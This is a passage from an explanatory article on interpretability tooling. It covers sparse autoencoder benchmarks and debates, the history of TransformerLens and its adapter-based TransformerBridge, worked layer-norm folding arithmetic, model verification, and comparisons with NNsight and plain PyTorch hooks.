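Absorption also showed that the usual scores were inadequate, since an SAE can improve its loss by absorbing more. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, including Lin, Tigges, Bloom, Chanin and Nanda, responded in 2025 with SAEBench. It tests SAEs on eight measures, among them absorption and how well a researcher can use the features to remove specific knowledge from a model. They ran it on more than 200 SAEs and found that better scores on reconstruction and sparsity did not reliably bring better results on practical tasks. The clearest case was Matryoshka SAEs, which scored slightly worse on the standard measures but much better at keeping concepts apart. In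 a Matryoshka SAE, the first few features have to rebuild the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them has to do the same, and so on. This makes a narrow feature less likely to take over part of a general one. SAELens added support for training a version of Matryoshka SAEs in October 2025.

Tests on real models are limited because nobody has a full list of the concepts a model uses. Chanin's SynthSAEBench avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,000 known features, according to *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026). Chanin then left Claude to improve an SAE on the benchmark overnight. By morning, the SAE's F1 score had risen from 0.88 to 0.95. This score combines how many true features an SAE detects with how rarely it raises false alarms. Such gains may not carry over to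 real models, since the artificial features only imitate real ones.

### Are SAEs worth the trouble?

In March 2025, Nanda's own team announced that it was giving fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. The team had tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including kinds that were missing from the training examples. Classifiers built on SAE features did worse than a linear probe, a much simpler method that learns a single direction from labelled examples. SAEs trained on chat data closed only about half the gap. Around the same time, researchers at Stanford found that SAEs also did worse than simple methods at steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. They reported the results in their benchmark paper, *AxBench: Steering LLMs? Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*.

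Two replies appeared later that year. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued that the steering tests had used the wrong features. Some features respond to a concept in the input, while others affect the output. When they selected the second kind, steering with SAEs worked two to three times better and came close to methods that use labelled data. Peng and colleagues accepted that SAEs are poor tools for acting on concepts a researcher can already name, but argued that they are good at discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. This reply is more persuasive, because a probe needs labelled examples and so can only find concepts its user has already thought of. But the concession is a large one, since many safety uses, such as detecting harmful requests, start from a known concept.

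Nanda funded Chanin five months after his decision, so he did not consider the tools useless. Google DeepMind later published Gemma Scope 2, which covers ten Gemma 3 models with more than 64 million features from SAEs and transcoders, which are related networks that imitate an MLP block. Alibaba has released SAEs for its Qwen models. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new SAE design by researchers in the company's fellowship programme, who call SAEs "a valuable tool".

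But SAEs are no longer the only option. Neuronpedia's main releases in 2026 include natural language autoencoders, a method from Anthropic in which one model translates an activation into English and a second translates it back. Lin and Chanin warn that the English can contain made-up claims, but they also found that the method sometimes produces passable descriptions of SAE features. In November the site returned to what it had started with, ordinary neurons, which need no SAE. It added 8.6 million of them from nine models, according to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*.

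## What research gets from the libraries, and where they have fallen short

The gallery on the TransformerLens website lists eight pieces of research that used the library. One of them, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), by Arthur Conmy and four co-authors, automated the kind of search that Wang and colleagues had done by hand. The algorithm works backwards from the model's output, removing one connection between components at a time and leaving it out if the output barely changes. This requires hooks throughout the model and a great many runs.

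Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak took on a smaller problem, looking for the heads that let a four-layer model predict the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. Nanda had trained the model and distributed it with the library. In the gallery's section for users' own examples, Connor Kissane repeats part of Anthropic's study of induction heads without needing Anthropic's own tools.

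The eight pieces all date from 2023, and Nanda wrote or co-wrote five of them, so they are weak evidence of how far the library has spread since. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, still describes TransformerLens as a key practical tool for experiments on circuits. In 2025 Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, who was supporting Meyer's appeal on Manifund, wrote that over 500 public GitHub repositories relied on the library, including some belonging to Meta, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. But a count like this doesn't distinguish published research from abandoned projects.

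### ARENA

TransformerLens probably owes much of its influence to teaching. ARENA is a training programme for people who want to do technical work in AI safety, and Callum McDougall wrote its interpretability tutorials using the library. Students code GPT-2 from scratch, then learn TransformerLens by studying induction heads, and later repeat the main experiments from *Interpretability in the Wild*, including activation patching. The tutorials include exercises, solutions and code to copy.

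McDougall wrote on Manifund that TransformerLens had been invaluable in creating ARENA. The course also makes the library harder to change, because people who take it learn TransformerLens' function and hook names and copy code into their own projects.

### Downloads, contributors and citations

DepScope reported 19,350 weekly downloads for TransformerLens at the end of April 2026, and 18,241 for SAELens a day later. These counts overlap because SAELens depends on TransformerLens, so a fresh installation of SAELens normally downloads both. In principle, most TransformerLens downloads could come from people installing SAELens.

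Download counts also don't measure how many people use a library. A server that tests a project after every change may download the library each time. A researcher who installed it once and uses it daily adds nothing to the weekly count. Other software copies packages in bulk. In an example from *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, a guide for Python developers, about 14% of a month's downloads of the testing tool pytest came from something other than pip, the standard installer.

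Snyk, a company that scans software packages for security problems, counted 50 contributors to SAELens in December 2024, but that total counts someone who corrected a typo the same as someone who wrote a major feature. Open pull requests and issues are a better guide to how well a library is maintained. Snyk's *transformer-lens* page listed 18 open pull requests and 84 open issues in September 2024, about five months after Meyer had cleared every pull request.

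Citations are also a poor measure of reliance. Dumas (2025) cites TransformerLens mainly to explain why he built his own tool, *nnterp*, on a competing library, and a researcher who uses TransformerLens through SAELens may cite only SAELens. All of these numbers show that many people have the libraries, but not which results would have been impossible without them.

### The cost of rewriting every model

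Larson considers adding new models the biggest problem with the first two versions of TransformerLens. Somebody had to translate each new architecture for HookedTransformer before the library could run it, so support fell behind the field and open requests for particular models kept increasing.

A rewritten model could also behave differently from the original. According to the release notes for TransformerLens 2.9.0, a number of models now behaved more like their versions in Hugging Face's library. One fix in that release was for BLOOM, a family of open models unrelated to Joseph Bloom, which had produced strange output when the library reused stored results to save time. The notes for version 2.15.1 describe a fix to how Llama models encode each token's position. Researchers who used the affected models in earlier versions may have been studying something slightly different from the model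 they named in their papers.

Other differences were deliberate. HookedTransformer changed a model's weights by default when it loaded them, mainly to make them easier to analyse. One of these changes, called folding, concerns layer normalisation, a step that many models apply before each attention or MLP block. The step subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which gives a standardised vector z. It then multiplies each entry by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. The next layer multiplies the result by its weights W and adds its bias b:

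W(γ ⊙ z + β) + b = (W diag γ)z + (Wβ + b)

Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and diag γ is the matrix with γ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. On the right-hand side, the scale and shift are part of the next layer's weights and bias, so the library can store W diag γ as the new weights and Wβ + b as the new bias, and drop γ and β.

Take z = (1, −1), γ = (3, 0.5), β = (1, 4), one row of weights W = (2, −1) and b = 0.5. The original model first computes γ ⊙ z + β = (4, 3.5) and then

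2 × 4 − 1 × 3.5 + 0.5 = 5

After folding, the weights are (6, −0.5) and the bias is 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 + 0.5 = −1.5, so the model computes

6 × 1 − 0.5 × (−1) − 1.5 = 5

The output is the same, but a hook placed just after the normalisation now reads (1, −1) instead of (4, 3.5).

HookedTransformer also centred some weights. One kind of centring removes the mean from what each component adds to the residual stream. Layer normalisation would subtract that mean anyway, so the predictions stay the same, but the stored activations change. An SAE trained on the original activations then receives slightly different inputs. Another kind shifts all the logits for a token by the same amount. This leaves the probabilities and logit differences intact, but the raw logits no longer match Hugging Face's.

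Folding is only safe if the model has the structure the algebra assumes. Arcee's Trinity models have extra normalisation steps after the attention and MLP blocks, which rescale each block's output before it enters the residual stream. When the developers tested one of these models in July 2026, folding raised its loss from 2.34 to 10.87, which is roughly the difference between guessing evenly among 10 tokens and among 50,000. They turned folding off for the whole family.

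### An adapter instead of a rewrite

TransformerBridge leaves the model in Hugging Face's code. For each architecture, a contributor writes an adapter, a Python class that specifies where the standard parts are. In the Llama example from TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide*, the adapter matches the library's `blocks` to Llama's `model.layers`, `attn` to `self_attn` and `unembed` to `lm_head`. It also records facts such as the type of normalisation, and specifies how to rearrange the weights into the shapes that TransformerLens users expect.

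When a researcher loads a model, the library downloads Hugging Face's version, picks the matching adapter and attaches hooks under uniform names. Every model in a family can use the same adapter. According to TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration*, people can also register an adapter from their own package. This resembles the plugin idea Meyer listed in 2024.

The bridge still has to reconstruct some calculations, because Hugging Face's code doesn't always expose the intermediate values researchers want. This brings back some of the old problem. For Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, the bridge at first rebuilt attention with Llama's method of encoding positions, and the logits differed from Hugging Face's by up to 13.6. Another bug left parts of the bridge in training mode, so models with dropout randomly zeroed some activations during ordinary use. The same prompt could give different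 results on different runs.

### Supported and verified models

At release, version 3.0 supported about 9,000 models across 48 architectures. Most were listed because an adapter existed for their architecture. Meyer called this "hypothetical support" while the bridge was in beta.

As of 7 July 2026, TransformerLens supported 15,585 models, of which its developers had verified 1,109, or about 7%, according to the commit history in the project's code repository, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*. The library had no adapter for another 484 architectures on Hugging Face. To verify a model, the developers run it alongside the Hugging Face original and compare the activations in four phases, each with a score and a threshold.

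An unverified model often works, since it may differ from a verified one only in its training. Size is a bigger concern. The developers ran the July tests on ordinary processors, which limited them to models of up to about 10 billion parameters. For some larger families they verified only a tiny stand-in, often one with random weights. Trinity's stand-in passed, but the trained model had a fault. An untrained model's normalisation scales are normally all 1, so folding them changes nothing, which would explain why the test missed the fault.

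### What 3.0 left out and what came later

The bridge keeps Hugging Face's weights as they are. A researcher who wants to reproduce older results has to call `enable_compatibility_mode()`, which applies the old folding and centring. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, a typical notebook needs a new import, a new loading call and this extra line. Without the line, an old analysis may give different numbers without raising an error.

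Four earlier loading options were missing at launch. Two had controlled how a model was placed on one or more GPUs, and a third had set the maximum text length. The fourth, `first_n_layers`, which contributors had added in version 2.5.0, loaded only a model's first layers. By the summer of 2026 the developers had restored loading across several GPUs.

Support for Mamba was also rough. Mamba models carry information forward in a running state, updated at each token, instead of using attention. Larson described the first adapters as proofs of concept, and the TransformerLens README lists them as experimental. The adapters reproduced Hugging Face's outputs exactly, but the main verification tool couldn't check them because it only worked on models with the parts of a transformer. The README still includes that limitation, though the July commits add Falcon Mamba 7B, a related model, to the verified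 models.

Larson's plan to have Claude draft adapters moved fastest. TransformerLens' *AGENTS.md*, a file of instructions for AI coding agents, includes a command that takes a model's Hugging Face name and starts adding support for it. In July a single contribution added more than 30 adapters, for models ranging from OpenAI's original GPT to Llama 4, and its commits list Claude Fable 5 as co-author. Much of what the maintainers know about the Trinity, ERNIE and dropout faults comes from the same batch of work. Claude also helped merge the code of six similar adapters, cutting it from 948 lines to 282.

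Drafting is therefore no longer the bottleneck it was, but somebody still has to check the results. The maintainers tell agents never to invent test counts and warn them that "Reviewers re-run." Larson's review of a different contribution, partly written with another Claude model, led to a fix for code that looked for the wrong label in saved files and would have rejected genuine ones.

HookedTransformer, the older class, now gets less attention from the maintainers, who have switched off its end-to-end tests and warn contributors to check changes to it by hand. Many published experiments depend on it, so anyone repeating one would be wise to install the library version used in the original.

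### NNsight and plain PyTorch

Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues introduced NNsight, the main alternative, in 2024. It has always worked on Hugging Face's own code. Dumas' tool, nnterp, adds uniform names to NNsight. Researchers can also work without an interpretability library by using the hooks built into PyTorch, the software that runs most of these models.

Suppose that a researcher wants to read or replace the residual stream after layer 5, first in GPT-2 and then in Llama. Each tool has its own way of naming the place:

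| Tool | GPT-2 | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch hook | `model.transformer.h[5]` | `model.model.layers[5]` |
| NNsight | `model.transformer.h[5].output` | `model.model.layers[5].output` |
| nnterp | `model.layers_output[5]` | `model.layers_output[5]` |
| TransformerBridge | `blocks.5.hook_out` | `blocks.5.hook_out` |

Changes in what a model's layers return are a bigger difficulty than the names. As Dumas explains, Llama layers used to return a tuple, a small bundle of values, with the activations first, so researchers wrote `output[0]` to get them. From version 4.54 of Hugging Face's library, Llama and Qwen layers returned the activations directly, and `output[0]` selected only the first prompt in a batch, often without an error message. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many experiments. nnterp tests each model when it loads, and these tests caught the change on the first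 day.

HookedTransformer was safe from this kind of accident because it ran its own code. TransformerBridge is exposed to it, and the maintainers warn in *AGENTS.md* that any minor Hugging Face release can break adapters. But TransformerBridge's outputs should match the original model's by default, as NNsight's do.

There is less evidence on speed. Dumas cites tests by NNsight's developers in which NNsight was at least as fast as TransformerLens and used less memory. The tests date from 2024, so the comparison was with HookedTransformer. TransformerBridge normally loads models in 32-bit precision, so the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 28 gigabytes, twice as much as in 16-bit. It also uses a slower form of attention that keeps the full grid of attention weights. nnterp uses that form only when a researcher asks for those weights.

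TransformerLens is the easiest choice for work on individual attention heads in small models. GPT-2 computes the three inputs to attention (queries, keys and values) in one step, and *TransformerBridge Model Structure* describes how TransformerLens' bridge separates them. When Dumas published nnterp, it didn't yet offer uniform access to queries, keys and values, and it lacked access to attention weights in four of the 26 Hugging Face model classes he had tested.

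NNsight is better suited to very large models, because researchers can run experiments remotely through a service called NDIF. It also works with architectures that have no TransformerLens adapter.

Plain hooks are the quickest way to work with a brand-new model. *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18*, on Hugging Face, used them to train an SAE when neither TransformerLens nor SAELens supported Qwen3.5's unusual mix of layers. TransformerLens supported that design by July 2026, but a researcher who can't wait for an adapter still has to write one or work without it.
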